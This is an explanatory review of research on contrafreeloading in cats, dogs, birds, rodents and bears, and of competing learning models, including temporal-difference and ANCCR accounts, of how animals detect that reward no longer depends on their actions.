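The idea that most animals prefer to work for food spread widely in 2021 with a study of cats. UC Davis' *Cats Prefer to Get Free Meals Rather Than Work for Them*, a news release, presented cats as an exception. The California Aggie's *Study finds domestic cats prefer freeloading to working for food* (2021) listed dogs first among the animals that prefer to work.

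In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) tested only 17 pet cats, at home, in ten trials each. Owners put half of the food on a tray and half in a puzzle from which the cat had to scoop it with a paw. Three other cats did not take part because they had refused to eat from the puzzle during training. None of the 17 ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle, and two of these ate none of it.

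Four cats ate almost as much from the puzzle as from the tray, and Delgado and colleagues classified them as willing to work. But these cats ate most of the food available, and a cat that empties both dishes will get half of its food from each, whatever it prefers. Feeding time can also be a misleading measure of preference. One of the four ate 83 grams from each source and always ate from the tray first, but it spent 87 percent of its feeding time at the puzzle because the puzzle took longer to empty.

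The time an animal spends at a food source can be a poor measure of its preference. Tao and colleagues classified six of their 12 budgerigars as strong contrafreeloaders because the birds spent more than half their time at the harder container. But well-fed birds went to that container first in only 31 of 56 trials, a rate consistent with chance. Those trials also included some in which both containers were covered, so no food was free.

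Cats got their reputation as the only animals that never contrafreeload from a 1971 laboratory study of six cats. All six finished the free food before they worked for more. But the experimenters had kept them at 85 to 90 percent of their normal weight, and hunger may have made them less inclined to work. Delgado and colleagues fed their cats normally, and five of the 17 ate from the food puzzle first at least once.

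Dogs behaved much like cats. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, knew of no earlier peer-reviewed study of contrafreeloading in dogs. They had the owners of 38 pet dogs divide each of ten test meals between a tray and a "snuffle mat", in which the dog had to sniff out dry food among strips of fleece. Thirty dogs went to the mat first at least once, so Rothkoff and colleagues counted them as willing to work. Of the 38 dogs, 22 clearly preferred the tray, 15 had no clear preference, and one preferred the mat.

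The standard for willingness was low, since a dog met it by choosing the mat at even one of ten meals. A dog that always wanted the tray but went to the wrong feeder one time in ten would have a 65 percent chance of meeting it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The one dog that seemed to prefer work went to the mat first at eight of ten meals. A dog choosing at random would do this at least eight times about 5 percent of the time, so one such result among 38 dogs could easily be luck.

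The dogs' behavior after their first choice is better evidence of willingness. All 38 left the tray for the mat and then returned to the tray, on average about once a meal. But some of these visits may have involved only sniffing or touching, because the researchers counted both along with eating.

Dogs whose owners rated them as heavier more often went to the mat first (*p* = 0.009). Rothkoff and colleagues suggest that these dogs were less hungry, but a dog may be heavy because it is always hungry. Earlier experience with puzzle feeders made no significant difference.

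Rothkoff and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of 21 kinds of animals, counting domestic chickens separately from their wild ancestors, red jungle fowl. Nearly all of the animals had shown some willingness to work, but studies had found a preference for working in only eight kinds, including starlings, crows, grey parrots and kea, a New Zealand parrot. Results conflicted for rats, pigs and domestic chickens, and cats had shown no preference. The reviewers found no tests of preference for the other nine, including grizzly bears, chimpanzees, goats and cattle.

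Researchers sometimes blur the distinction. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots* (2023) defines contrafreeloading as a preference for working, then lists many species in which other researchers have demonstrated it, including bears, chimpanzees, goats and cattle.

Pigeons were also among the nine kinds of animal for which the review had no preference test, but *Pigeons Consistently Prefer Easy Over Harder Access to Food* (Anselme, Dreher and Güntürkün, 2018) had reported one. Over six sessions, pigeons chose between a bowl of uncovered grain and one of grain covered with sawdust. They preferred the uncovered grain, even after receiving a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, although dopamine makes rodents more likely to prefer earned food.

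McGowan, in *Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading* (2007), found that captive grizzly bears spent more time handling devices with hidden food than empty ones, and did not always eat the food they got out. The bears wanted more than a meal, but food still mattered, as it did for Neuringer's animals. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* (2022) reports that captive maned wolves got half of their diet from food scattered in the vegetation when they could have eaten from a tray. They were willing to work for food, but did not prefer to by the usual standard of getting more than half of it that way.

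McGowan also studied chickens and mice. The chickens could eat small particles of food or larger ones, which gave them more food per peck. Roosters behaved as if to get the most energy for their effort, while hens varied. The mice had to work increasingly hard to reach various resources, and they were most strongly motivated to reach items with no food value and an opportunity to work for food. This is some of the best evidence that an animal values the chance to work, because the mice did extra work to get it. But they remained highly motivated to reach every resource, so some of the attraction may have been access to a different place.

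Young children sometimes prefer to work too. In another of Singh's experiments, which Mishima describes, five- and six-year-olds could get marbles by pressing a lever or by sitting in a chair on the other side of the room. They earned 63 percent of their marbles with the lever. But the chair supplied marbles only while a child sat in it, so a child who chose it couldn't do anything else.

Nearly all of the animal evidence comes from laboratories, zoos, farms and homes. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* (2020) notes that nobody had reported contrafreeloading in wild animals. Wild animals seldom have a dependable supply of free food next to identical food that takes work, so the lack of reports may mean only that they rarely face the choice.

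## Why animals work for food they could have for free

Some explanations of contrafreeloading attribute it to how experimenters train and test their animals. According to others, working gives an animal something besides food, such as a light or sound, knowledge of where else it could eat, or the satisfaction of searching or being in control. These explanations differ on whether an animal will stop working once it knows its surroundings well.

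### Practice with the lever and fear of the dish

In many experiments, a rat earns hundreds of pellets by pressing a lever before it first finds free food in a dish. It may then keep pressing because it is used to eating that way, or because it is wary of eating from something new. Steve Osborne made this argument in a 1977 review, which Bean, Mason and Bateson discuss in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings* (1999). If the earned food is the newer source, its novelty can also attract the animal.

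Carlson and Riccio showed that a little experience with free food can matter a lot. Hungry rats earned one pellet per lever press in nine daily half-hour sessions, then had three test sessions with a dish of 300 free pellets also in the box. Some rats also received 30 of the same pellets a day in their home cages, for ten days before lever training, during the ten days of training, or in both periods. Other rats found a different kind of pellet in both the dish and the feeder when testing began.

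| Treatment | Median share of pellets earned, first test day | Second day | Third day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pellets | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Free pellets before lever training | 73% | 80% | 81% |
| Free pellets during lever training | 69% | 81% | 81% |
| Free pellets in both periods | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| Trained with sucrose pellets, tested with ordinary ones | 71% | 84% | 83% |
| Trained with ordinary pellets, tested with sucrose ones | 39% | 30% | 53% |

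Thirty pellets added a negligible amount to a rat's daily food, but all three groups that got them earned a significantly smaller share of their pellets on the first test day. The differences were not significant on later days. In another experiment, nine rats ate from the dish for ten minutes while a plastic sheet blocked the lever. The next day they earned 63 percent of their pellets, compared with 94 percent for rats without this experience. Carlson and Riccio gave free pellets to every rat whose lever they blocked, so the blocking itself may have had some effect.

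Carlson and Riccio explain these results by proposing that food is a signal to respond. A rat that has only received these pellets by pressing will treat each one as a cue to press again, even if it came from the dish. Giving the rat pellets in its home cage weakens the cue, and a new kind of pellet has not become a cue. This may also explain why Taylor's rats took nearly all their water from the dish, since laboratory rats drink freely in their home cages all their lives.

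Fear of the dish is a weaker explanation in this case. The dish was in the box throughout training, so every group was familiar with its look and smell, although the rats had never eaten from it.

Training therefore explains much of the lever pressing that rats do when free food is available. Taylor's rats spent a whole day eating from the dish before they had a choice, and most of them came to prefer it. But *Free food or earned food?* points out that animals also contrafreeload without prior training, and unequal practice cannot explain those cases.

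### Lights and sounds that come with earned food

When a rat presses a lever, the feeder clicks, a light may flash and a pellet rattles into the cup. None of this happens when the rat eats from a dish of free pellets. According to the stimulus-change account, the animal works partly for these sights and sounds. They could be rewarding because they have accompanied food, or because animals find some change in their surroundings rewarding in itself.

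Wallace, Osborne and colleagues reported in 1973 that a stimulus change that accompanies food keeps animals responding when free food is present. Osborne and Shelby (1975) studied this effect in *Stimulus change as a factor in response maintenance with free food available*, using rats that pressed for pellets beside a full dish. At first, both lights and sounds accompanied the earned food. The effect would also explain why a light kept some of the pigeons in Mishima's review pecking when they earned no food.

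*Free food or earned food?* concludes from earlier experiments that contrafreeloading increases with the amount of change that accompanies earned food up to a point, then decreases. A faint click may interest a rat, but a loud buzzer may frighten it.

The account is weaker at explaining why animals work for food that comes without signals. Forkman (1996), in *The foraging behaviour of Mongolian gerbils*, let gerbils look for seeds either on a surface where the seeds were easy to see or on one that camouflaged them. The gerbils preferred the camouflaged seeds, even though there was no lever, click or light. A defender could reply that finding a seed itself changes what the gerbil sees, but that would make the account one about discovery, which is close to the idea that animals work for information.

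### Sampling a source that may become the better one

In *Free food or earned food?*, Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus call their explanation "information primacy". A wild animal's best feeding place may fail without warning. An animal that has kept checking the poorer places will know where to go next, so it can benefit from spending some time at them even while better food is available. Inglis and colleagues also accept that lights and sounds reward the animal, and they think animals evolved to find such stimuli rewarding because attending to them brings useful knowledge.

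A simple calculation, which is not part of their model, shows when checking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the good source fails tomorrow, *q* the chance that what the animal learns today will still be true, and *s* the search time it saves if it knows the next best place. Checking today then saves an average of *p* × *q* × *s*. If *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 60 minutes, the average saving is 3 minutes, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. Checking is most useful when the world changes at an intermediate rate, because *p* is zero if nothing changes and *q* is zero if everything changes overnight.

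The model that Inglis and colleagues built in 1997 uses fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. An animal can be 0.7 "hungry", for example. Rules stated in words combine hunger, the effort needed to earn food, and the amount of stimulus change that comes with earning it. The model predicts that contrafreeloading decreases as hunger or effort increases, and is highest at a moderate amount of stimulus change. It reproduced the results of earlier experiments, but this is only modest support for the model because its variables came from a review of those experiments.

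*An information primacy model of exploratory and foraging behaviour* (Inglis, 2001) describes a later model that deals with uncertainty directly. A simulated animal gets steadily hungrier and moves among places that may hold different amounts of food. It can be uncertain whether it has visited a place before, how much the food there varies, and whether its knowledge is out of date. Visiting a place reduces all these uncertainties, and the animal gives most weight to what it learned recently. The model reproduces contrafreeloading and several other animal behaviors, such as patrolling a territory and learning the layout of a place without reward.

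Some animals will seek information that they can't use. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes mice that could choose between odors that signaled whether a reward was coming and odors that were uninformative. The mice usually chose the informative odors, and would give up some reward to get them. This supports the premise that information can be rewarding, although an odor that predicts a reward may also become attractive simply because the reward follows it.

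The predicted effect of uncertainty is hard to test. Bean and colleagues recount that Forkman found in 1991 that gerbils worked less for food when the quality of the feeding places varied a lot from one session to the next. Forkman's explanation was that knowledge of such a changeable environment would soon be useless. But Bean and colleagues point out that the opposite result would have fitted the account equally well, because in a constant environment the gerbils would have had nothing new to learn. In the calculation above, greater variability raises *p* and lowers *q*, so an experimenter can't make a firm prediction from the account without estimating both.

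### Hidden food and visible food

A clearer prediction is that animals should not work for information they can get by looking. In two of the four experiments in Forkman's 1996 study, gerbils could see all the food. They chose between seeds with and without husks in one experiment, and between seeds glued to a stick and seeds in a bowl in the other. They preferred the easy food both times. In the other two experiments, the food that took more work was hidden under lids or hard to see on a camouflaging surface, and the gerbils preferred to work for it.

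Lids, husks and glue require different actions, so the gerbils might have liked lifting lids more than removing husks. Bean and colleagues kept the action the same. They gave eight wild-caught starlings an open dish of turkey crumbs and a second dish of 50 grams of crumbs mixed into 400 grams of sand. A thin plastic sheet covered the second dish, and the birds had to pierce it with their beaks and probe the sand. The sheet was transparent for four days and opaque for four days, with half of the birds starting on each.

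The birds ate more from the open dish when the sheet was transparent and more from the covered dish when it was opaque. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). An earlier test had shown that the birds could not smell whether a dish contained food, so with the opaque sheet they had to probe to find out.

Unequal training is also unlikely to explain the result, because the birds had practiced with both kinds of cover and by the end ate about as much through one as through the other. If they had been afraid of the open dish, they should have avoided it whichever cover was on the other dish. The stimulus-change account fits the result better, because piercing an opaque sheet reveals something new and piercing a transparent one does not.

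But the information account does not explain everything the starlings did. During practice, when both dishes were covered and held the same mixture, the birds should have eaten more from the opaque one, since they could inspect the other by eye. They did not, and Bean and colleagues suggest that information is worth little when the dishes are equally good. The birds also kept working for hidden food throughout the four days, although they should have learned what was there from a few pecks on the first day. They may have been checking how much food remained, but they would have had to notice changes of less than a gram in a dish that held 450 grams.

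Captive grizzly bears provide weaker evidence. In *Contrafreeloading in grizzly bears*, McGowan, Robbins and colleagues (2010) offered six bears loose apples, apples in cardboard boxes and empty boxes. In hour-long observations, the bears spent 1,060 seconds handling the loose apples, 524 handling the boxes with apples and 105 handling the empty boxes. Five of the six ate apples from the boxes, though they ate more of the free ones.

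An earlier experiment used ice instead of boxes. Four bears chose among loose apples, loose salmon, both foods frozen in ice, and plain ice. They handled loose apples for 1,122 seconds and frozen apples for 27, and loose salmon for 874 seconds and frozen salmon for 76. Only two bears ate any food from the ice. *Contrafreeloading in grizzly bears* reports that all four still spent more time on ice that contained food than on plain ice, however much the experimenters had restricted their food.

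The experimenters interpreted the bears' interest in concealed food as information-seeking. But bears have an excellent sense of smell and probably know which box contains apples before touching it. An animal that wanted only to eat would also spend more time on a box of apples than on an empty one. The experiments had no control like the transparent sheet, where the food took just as much work to reach but held no surprise.

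### How much work the information takes

If animals work in order to learn, those that work more should know more. Bean and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 12 other starlings. For an hour a day over three days, each bird had four dishes with differently colored rims. One held only crumbs, one held a quarter crumbs and the rest sand, one held an eighth crumbs and the rest sand, and one held only sand. On the fourth day the experimenters removed the best dish and filled the other three with plain sand, so the birds could choose only from memory.

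Nine of the 12 starlings went first to the dish that had been second best, as did nine of 11 when the experimenters repeated the procedure. About four birds would have done so by chance each time, so the starlings had learned something about food they did not need.

However, the birds that chose correctly had not worked significantly more than the others. Bean and colleagues then varied the birds' hunger, because Inglis and Ferguson had found in 1986 that hungry starlings work less for food when free food is available. This time the birds had the four dishes for only one day before the test, and some had gone eight hours without food the day before they got them. Among the birds that later made a choice in the test, these hungrier birds took about 14 percent of their food from the two poorer dishes, and the rest took about 34 percent. Every bird then went two hours without food before the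 test. Nine of the 12 hungrier birds chose correctly, as did seven of the 10 others, so cutting the work by more than half had no visible effect on what the birds knew.

With only 12 birds, a real difference could have gone unnoticed. In four of Bean and colleagues' five comparisons, the birds that chose correctly had worked more on average, but none of the differences was significant, and all five comparisons involved the same birds. A bird that chose wrongly also lost very little, because it could hop to the next dish. The experimenters measured work by the food a bird ate, so a bird that sifted the sand or tasted a crumb without swallowing it could have learned a lot without being recorded as working.

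Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that animals work only for information. Great tits in a 1978 experiment by Krebs and colleagues learned with far less effort. They tried two new feeding places of different quality, then fed almost entirely at the better one. Luck Lab's *Contra-freeloading*, a blog post from a laboratory at the University of California, Davis, raises the same objection. Under some conditions, animals press a lever very fast for food even when free food is beside them, far more often than checking now and then that the lever still works would require.

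### Valuing the search, or the control

An animal may do more work than it needs to do to gather information because it likes the activity. Bean and colleagues summarize a 1987 critique of Inglis and Ferguson's starling experiment, in which Alex Kacelnik argued that starlings may probe the ground because probing is rewarding in itself. Wild starlings get much of their food by probing, so a bird that enjoyed it would usually eat well. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging* similarly treats grey parrots' work for food as a sign of a need to forage.

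Foraging can also have physical benefits. *Domestic cattle (Bos taurus taurus) are motivated to obtain forage* reports that heifers on a high-roughage diet worked for feed they could have had without effort. The experimenters suggest that cattle may forage for reasons other than getting calories quickly, such as keeping the rumen (the first chamber of the stomach) healthy.

Parrots may contrafreeload, or work for food they could have for free, as a kind of play. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* discusses a study by Smith and colleagues of grey parrots that lived in a stimulating environment with unlimited food. Smith and colleagues argued that a bird is likely to contrafreeload when it treats the task as play, which animals do for its own sake when they are safe and in a good mood. Stress easily interrupts play. If hunger does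 too, either play or information-seeking could explain why hungry animals work less.

In the experiments with hidden and visible food, a starling pierced the same plastic and probed the same sand whether or not it could see the crumbs. If it had simply liked probing, hiding the crumbs should have made no difference. Forkman's gerbils refused to husk seeds or pull them off a stick, although gerbils handle seeds in similar ways in the wild. Neither the starlings nor the gerbils valued just any kind of work.

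The animals may still have valued searching. A search ends once the animal sees the food, so an animal that enjoyed looking for things would behave much as the starlings and gerbils did. It would also keep searching after it had learned what it needed to know, as the starlings seem to have done.

Control is another possible reward. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* describes Robert White's theory that animals need to control and change their surroundings, so succeeding at a task is rewarding in itself. The theory is compatible with the information account, since an animal could want both information and control. It is also consistent with Neuringer's finding that his animals stopped responding once their responses produced no food, because a lever that does nothing gives no control.

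Control explains some results that information does not. Singh's rats preferred a lever to a timer that delivered food just as often, although they could learn about both sources by using them. *Domestic cattle* cites a report that Japanese macaques contrafreeloaded to watch video clips, and an animal learns no more from the clips by working for them than by watching them for free. But Morgan's rats preferred the timer, and control does not explain why starlings and gerbils cared whether they could see the food, since a gerbil that pulls a seed off a stick has as much control over its food as one that lifts a lid.

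### Whether the work fades

An animal that works only for information should work less as it gets to know a stable environment. In Inglis's later model, it would not stop entirely, because old knowledge becomes unreliable and the animal has to check again from time to time. An animal that values searching or control for its own sake has no such reason to work less.

Rats generally behave as the information account predicts when they have enough time. Taylor's rats took a growing share of their pellets from the dish over 15 days, and Carlson and Riccio note that other studies with long periods of free feeding found no preference for earned food. But the same decline would occur if the rats were gradually losing a habit learned in training, or if the pellets were ceasing to act as a signal to press. Starlings are a better test because they search for hidden food without having to learn an artificial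 task. Their work did not decline over four days, but that may have been too short a time.

*Domestication effects on foraging behaviour* compared two strains of chicken, bred over many generations for eggs or meat, with their wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl. It found that the domestic birds were less inclined to explore and feed from hidden food. Rothkoff and colleagues explain that this is expected under the information account, because animals that don't depend on finding unpredictable food have less need to keep track of it. But breeders may also have favored birds that put their energy into eggs and meat, in which case the domestic strains would avoid unnecessary activity of any kind.

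The data favor information as the reason untrained animals work for some kinds of food and not others, but they do not support the stronger claim that animals work only while they have something to learn. The starlings worked more than they needed to, and *Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading* proposes that captive animals with reliable food keep an urge to search that would help them survive in the wild. If so, the urge evolved because searching provides information, but the individual animal searches because it likes to and could go on working in a cage where nothing ever changes.

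When food starts to come on a timer and pressing a lever no longer affects it, an animal that wants information should press occasionally to find out whether pressing has begun to matter again, and less often the longer it has no effect. Such checks could account for some of the responding that remains under free reward. But the rats that Brackney and colleagues studied kept starting bouts of pressing at close to their usual rate, which is much more often than occasional checks would require.

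## How a learner could detect that reward no longer depends on its actions

An animal in a Skinner box cannot observe the reward schedule. It has to work out whether pressing still affects food delivery using only when it pressed, when it rested and when food came. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed several calculations it might use, which differ in what the animal has to remember, how quickly its pressing would slow, and whether it would ever stop pressing completely.

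### Comparing pressing with resting

A simple learner could keep running estimates of how much food arrives in a second when it presses and in a second when it doesn't. With the probabilities used earlier, a press brings an average of 0.05 pellets in training and resting brings none, so pressing is better by 0.05 pellets. Free pellets raise the average for resting to 0.05 as well, and the difference disappears. A learner that chose only by the amount of food would then be indifferent between pressing and resting, so it would have no reason to stop pressing.

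Once pellets are free, pressing and resting earn the same reward, so resting is better only because it takes less effort. If the effort of a press offsets the value of 0.002 of a pellet, pressing has a net value of 0.048 both in training and after pellets become free, while the value of resting rises from 0 to 0.05. Resting is then better by only 0.002, a twenty-fourth of the advantage that pressing had in training.

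A learner can discover that reward no longer depends on its actions only by resting, because pressing brings exactly as much food as before. If it corrects its estimate of the reward from resting by 1 percent of the error during each second of rest, the estimate will take about 320 such seconds, on average, to rise from 0 to 0.048. A rat that presses in half of the seconds would need almost 11 minutes. People do not seem to keep their estimates for responding and resting entirely separate. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, their rate of responding also varied with the rate of rewards that did not depend on their responses.

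Animals also don't always choose the better option. Modelers usually assume that the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage. In the table, the chance of pressing is 1/(1 + e^(−100*d*)), where *d* is the advantage of pressing, measured in pellets. The number 100 sets how consistently the animal chooses the better option, and its value is arbitrary.

| Effort of a press, in pellets | Chance of a press each second in training | Chance once resting brings as much food |
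|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.002 | 99% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 12% |
| 0.03 | 88% | 5% |

If pressing has little downside for a rat, imprecise choice alone keeps it pressing often, even without habit or accidental reward. Pressing falls close to zero only if the downside equals a large fraction of the value of the 0.05 pellets that a press earned in training. The downside may include more than muscular effort, since a rat that presses also gives up grooming, exploring and the other activities that Herrnstein's equation counts as sources of reward.

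An animal's response rate gives a rough idea of how much effort each response takes. Pérez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe a model by Niv and colleagues in which an animal responds faster until the extra food is no longer worth the extra effort. On a variable-interval schedule that offers one reward a minute, an animal that responds *x* times a minute gains about 1/(1 + *x*)² of a reward by adding one more response. If it settles at 30 responses a minute, the effort of one response must offset about a thousandth of a reward. Pigeons peck at least that fast on such schedules, so by this reasoning a peck takes very little effort, and a pigeon has little to gain by giving up useless ones.

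In experiments with people, a response often takes practically no effort. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, point out that someone who wants as many rewards as possible should then respond at full speed whenever the contingency is positive, even if it has just fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. They use this to criticize an earlier study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients kept responding more than healthy people did. The earlier researchers attributed this to habit, but the difference appeared mostly when responding still made a reward slightly more likely.

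### Correlating rates

Hammond doubted that a rat divides its time into seconds with and without a press. As Pérez and Dickinson explain, William Baum proposed a measure in 1973 that instead divides a session into longer stretches and compares the number of responses in each with the number of rewards. If pressing produces food, the stretches with more presses should also have more food.

| Stretch of time | Presses | Pellets when pressing earns them | Pellets when they are free |
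|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In this invented example, the rat gets six pellets whether or not they depend on its presses. The correlation between presses and pellets is 0.99 when the pellets depend on pressing and exactly zero when they don't.

Pérez and Dickinson turned this measure into a model of what the animal might compute. Their simulated rat remembers only the last 20 stretches, each 20 seconds long, and recalculates the correlation after each new one. In their main simulations, its tendency to press is half the current correlation plus half the average of all earlier correlations.

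This rule produces a sharp fall followed by a long tail. If the correlation averaged 0.4 over 1,000 stretches of training (about five and a half hours) and then dropped to zero, the rat's tendency to press would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 within seven minutes, once its memory contained only stretches with free food. The remaining 0.2 would come from the long-run average, which would take another 1,000 stretches to halve. Twice as much training would make the tail last twice as long. The decline that Alcalá and colleagues recorded had a similar shape.

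The model also reproduces selective degradation, if the rat calculates a separate correlation for each food. It handles extinction less well, because a correlation is undefined when there are no rewards in memory, so the tendency to press would stay the same when the food stopped. The correlation is also undefined when there are no presses, so a rat that had stopped pressing could not learn that pressing had begun to work again. Pérez and Dickinson therefore add a habit system, which can weaken when presses go unrewarded.

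The best evidence for the correlation account comes from comparing ratio and interval schedules. On a ratio schedule, twice as many presses bring twice as many pellets. On an interval schedule, a rat that already presses often gets almost no extra pellets by pressing more, so the correlation between pressing and reward is low. In a 1983 experiment that Pérez and Dickinson describe, Dickinson and colleagues gave rats on the two kinds of schedule the same chance of a pellet per press, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness. Only the rats from the ratio schedule pressed less afterward, as if only they had learned that pressing produced pellets. In a similar comparison by Reed in 2001, people judged their key presses more effective on ratio schedules.

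If the correlation account is right, a rat trained on an interval schedule has had little evidence that pressing matters, so free food will change that evidence less. But when Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on two levers with interval schedules and different foods, the rats avoided the lever whose food had become unattractive. The account can explain this if switching between levers keeps the rate of pressing on each one changing, so that the rat can see the food change with it. A 2020 study cited by Molinero and colleagues is harder for the account to explain, because Garr and colleagues concluded from it that goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the correlation between action and outcome.

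*Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm* presents a newer version of Baum's idea that leaves out the calculation inside the animal. In this version, food prompts the activities that vary with it. A pigeon would then peck less once food was free because the food no longer varied with pecking and so no longer prompted it.

### Prediction errors and the value of waiting

Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Sutton and Barto developed, works from moment to moment. The learner gives each situation a value, its estimate of the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Whenever the situation changes, it calculates a prediction error:

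δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is any reward that has just arrived, *V* is the value of a situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. A positive error means things have turned out better than expected, so the learner raises the value of the earlier situation by a fraction of the error.

Suppose an animal is waiting when a cue that usually leads to food comes on. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, the value of the cue 0.8 and the value of waiting 0.2. The prediction error at the cue is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. If a free reward worth 1 arrives instead while the animal is waiting, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.98, and a learner that corrects a tenth of each error raises the value of waiting to about 0.30. The next time the cue comes on, the error is 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42. If free rewards continue and the value of waiting settles at 0.5, the error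 at the cue falls to 0.22.

The cue leads to food as often as before, and its value is still 0.8. It is less of an improvement over waiting because free rewards have made waiting more valuable. According to *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), earlier attempts to explain contingency degradation this way failed because they did not properly represent the time between cues. Unless a model assigns a value to waiting, free rewards cannot raise that value.

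Qian and colleagues connect the prediction error to actions through the "advantage" of an action, which is the value of taking it minus the value of the situation. The value of the situation depends on what the learner usually does there. Suppose that in training a rat presses in half of the seconds, a press is worth 0.048 pellets after subtracting its cost of 0.002, and resting is worth nothing. Each second is then worth an average of 0.024 pellets, so pressing has an advantage of 0.024. Once resting brings as much food as pressing, each second is worth an average of 0.049 pellets, and the advantage of pressing falls to −0.001.

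A learner that strengthened or weakened pressing in proportion to its advantage would give it up far more slowly than it had learned it. If pressing took no effort, the advantage would be zero and the learner would have no reason to change. A slow loss of pressing fits the decline in some experiments, but not the abrupt fall in Alcalá's. Either pressing requires more than a tiny amount of effort from rats, or they also use another calculation.

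### The dispute over dopamine

The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembles the prediction error. The neurons respond to unexpected food at first, and later to the cue that predicts it, so neuroscientists have used dopamine to test explanations of contingency degradation. The experiments in the current dispute concern cues rather than actions. The mice got their reward whatever they did, and the experimenters mainly measured how much the mice licked in anticipation.

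Qian and colleagues trained thirsty mice with two odors. One led to a drop of water three times in four, and the other never did. Forty percent of trials were blank, with no odor and no water. For some mice, the experimenters then delivered water without warning on three quarters of the blank trials. Other mice got the same extra water, but a third odor preceded it.

The usual measure of contingency is the probability of water after the first odor minus the probability on all other trials. It falls from 0.75 to 0.25 whether the added water is announced or unannounced, because the first probability stays at 0.75 while the second rises from 0 to 0.5. Yet only the mice with unannounced water licked less after the first odor. Both groups got the same amount of water, so fullness cannot explain the difference. The dopamine response to the odor fell sharply in eight mice with unannounced water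 and by a smaller amount in five mice with announced water.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference by how soon the extra water could arrive. When the water is unannounced, a drop may come at the next moment while the mouse waits. When an odor announces the water, a mouse that smells nothing knows that any drop must still be preceded by an odor and a delay, so waiting is worth less.

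But this works only with a suitable model of waiting. A model with perfect timing of the whole interval predicted the same fall in both groups. A model with one unchanging waiting state reproduced the pattern, but only with steeper discounting of future reward than earlier studies had found. The most successful model divided waiting into an early and a late part, with the mouse becoming steadily more certain that it was in the late part. The licking of mice in the group with unannounced water supports this model. They stopped licking after the odor that never led to water, which signaled that no drop could come for a while, and then gradually started again. Small neural networks that learned only from odors and rewards developed a similar division.

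The rival theory looks backward. ANCCR, short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", is a model in which an animal asks at each reward whether the cue came before it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* explains how the animal can turn the answer into a prediction:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward)/P(cue)

Of every 100 trials in Qian's experiment, 40 have the first odor, and 30 of those end in water. Every reward follows the odor, so the prediction is 1 × 30/40 = 0.75. Adding 30 drops of water without that odor halves the first term, because the odor now precedes only half of the rewards, but it also doubles the number of rewards, so the prediction is still 0.5 × 60/40 = 0.75. ANCCR nevertheless predicts a weaker response to the odor, because it also compares how often the odor precedes reward with how often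 it would by chance. The odor precedes half of the rewards whether or not another odor signals the rest, so the model predicts a similar fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced their results.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) defended ANCCR against Qian's results in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. When two cues lead to the same reward, animals often learn to treat them alike. In the group with announced water, an odor still preceded every drop, so a general link between odors and water could protect the response to the first odor. Unannounced water would weaken both this general link and the specific link between the first odor and water. Jeong and colleagues report that ANCCR fits Qian's results once they add this kind of generalization. As evidence of generalization, they note that Qian's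 mice learned the third odor quickly.

The addition is plausible, but Jeong and colleagues made it after they knew the result. The same criticism applies to some extent to Qian and colleagues, who tried several descriptions of waiting before they found one that worked well.

Jeong and colleagues also have new evidence that is harder for their opponents to explain. They taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar water half of the time. One group then heard the first tone without any reward until they stopped licking for it. Another group also heard the first tone without reward, but between trials in which the second tone still brought sugar water. After both groups had stopped responding to both tones, the experimenters restored the original rule. The first group began licking for the first tone again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40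 percent of its mice never relearned.

ANCCR predicts this because an animal revises its memory of what precedes reward only when it gets a reward. The link between the first tone and reward should therefore survive when the tone is played without rewards, but not when rewards come without the tone. In support of this explanation, relearning was still slow in a further group whose rewarded trials with the second tone began only after the mice had stopped responding to the first. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine at the moment of reward, the mice relearned quickly. The kind of neural network that Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce the difference in relearning between the first two groups.

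If animals learned about actions the way they learn about tones, free reward would erase what they had learned more thoroughly than extinction does. Epstein and Skinner's pigeons began pecking again when the free food stopped, which suggests otherwise. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results with pigeons differ from theirs.

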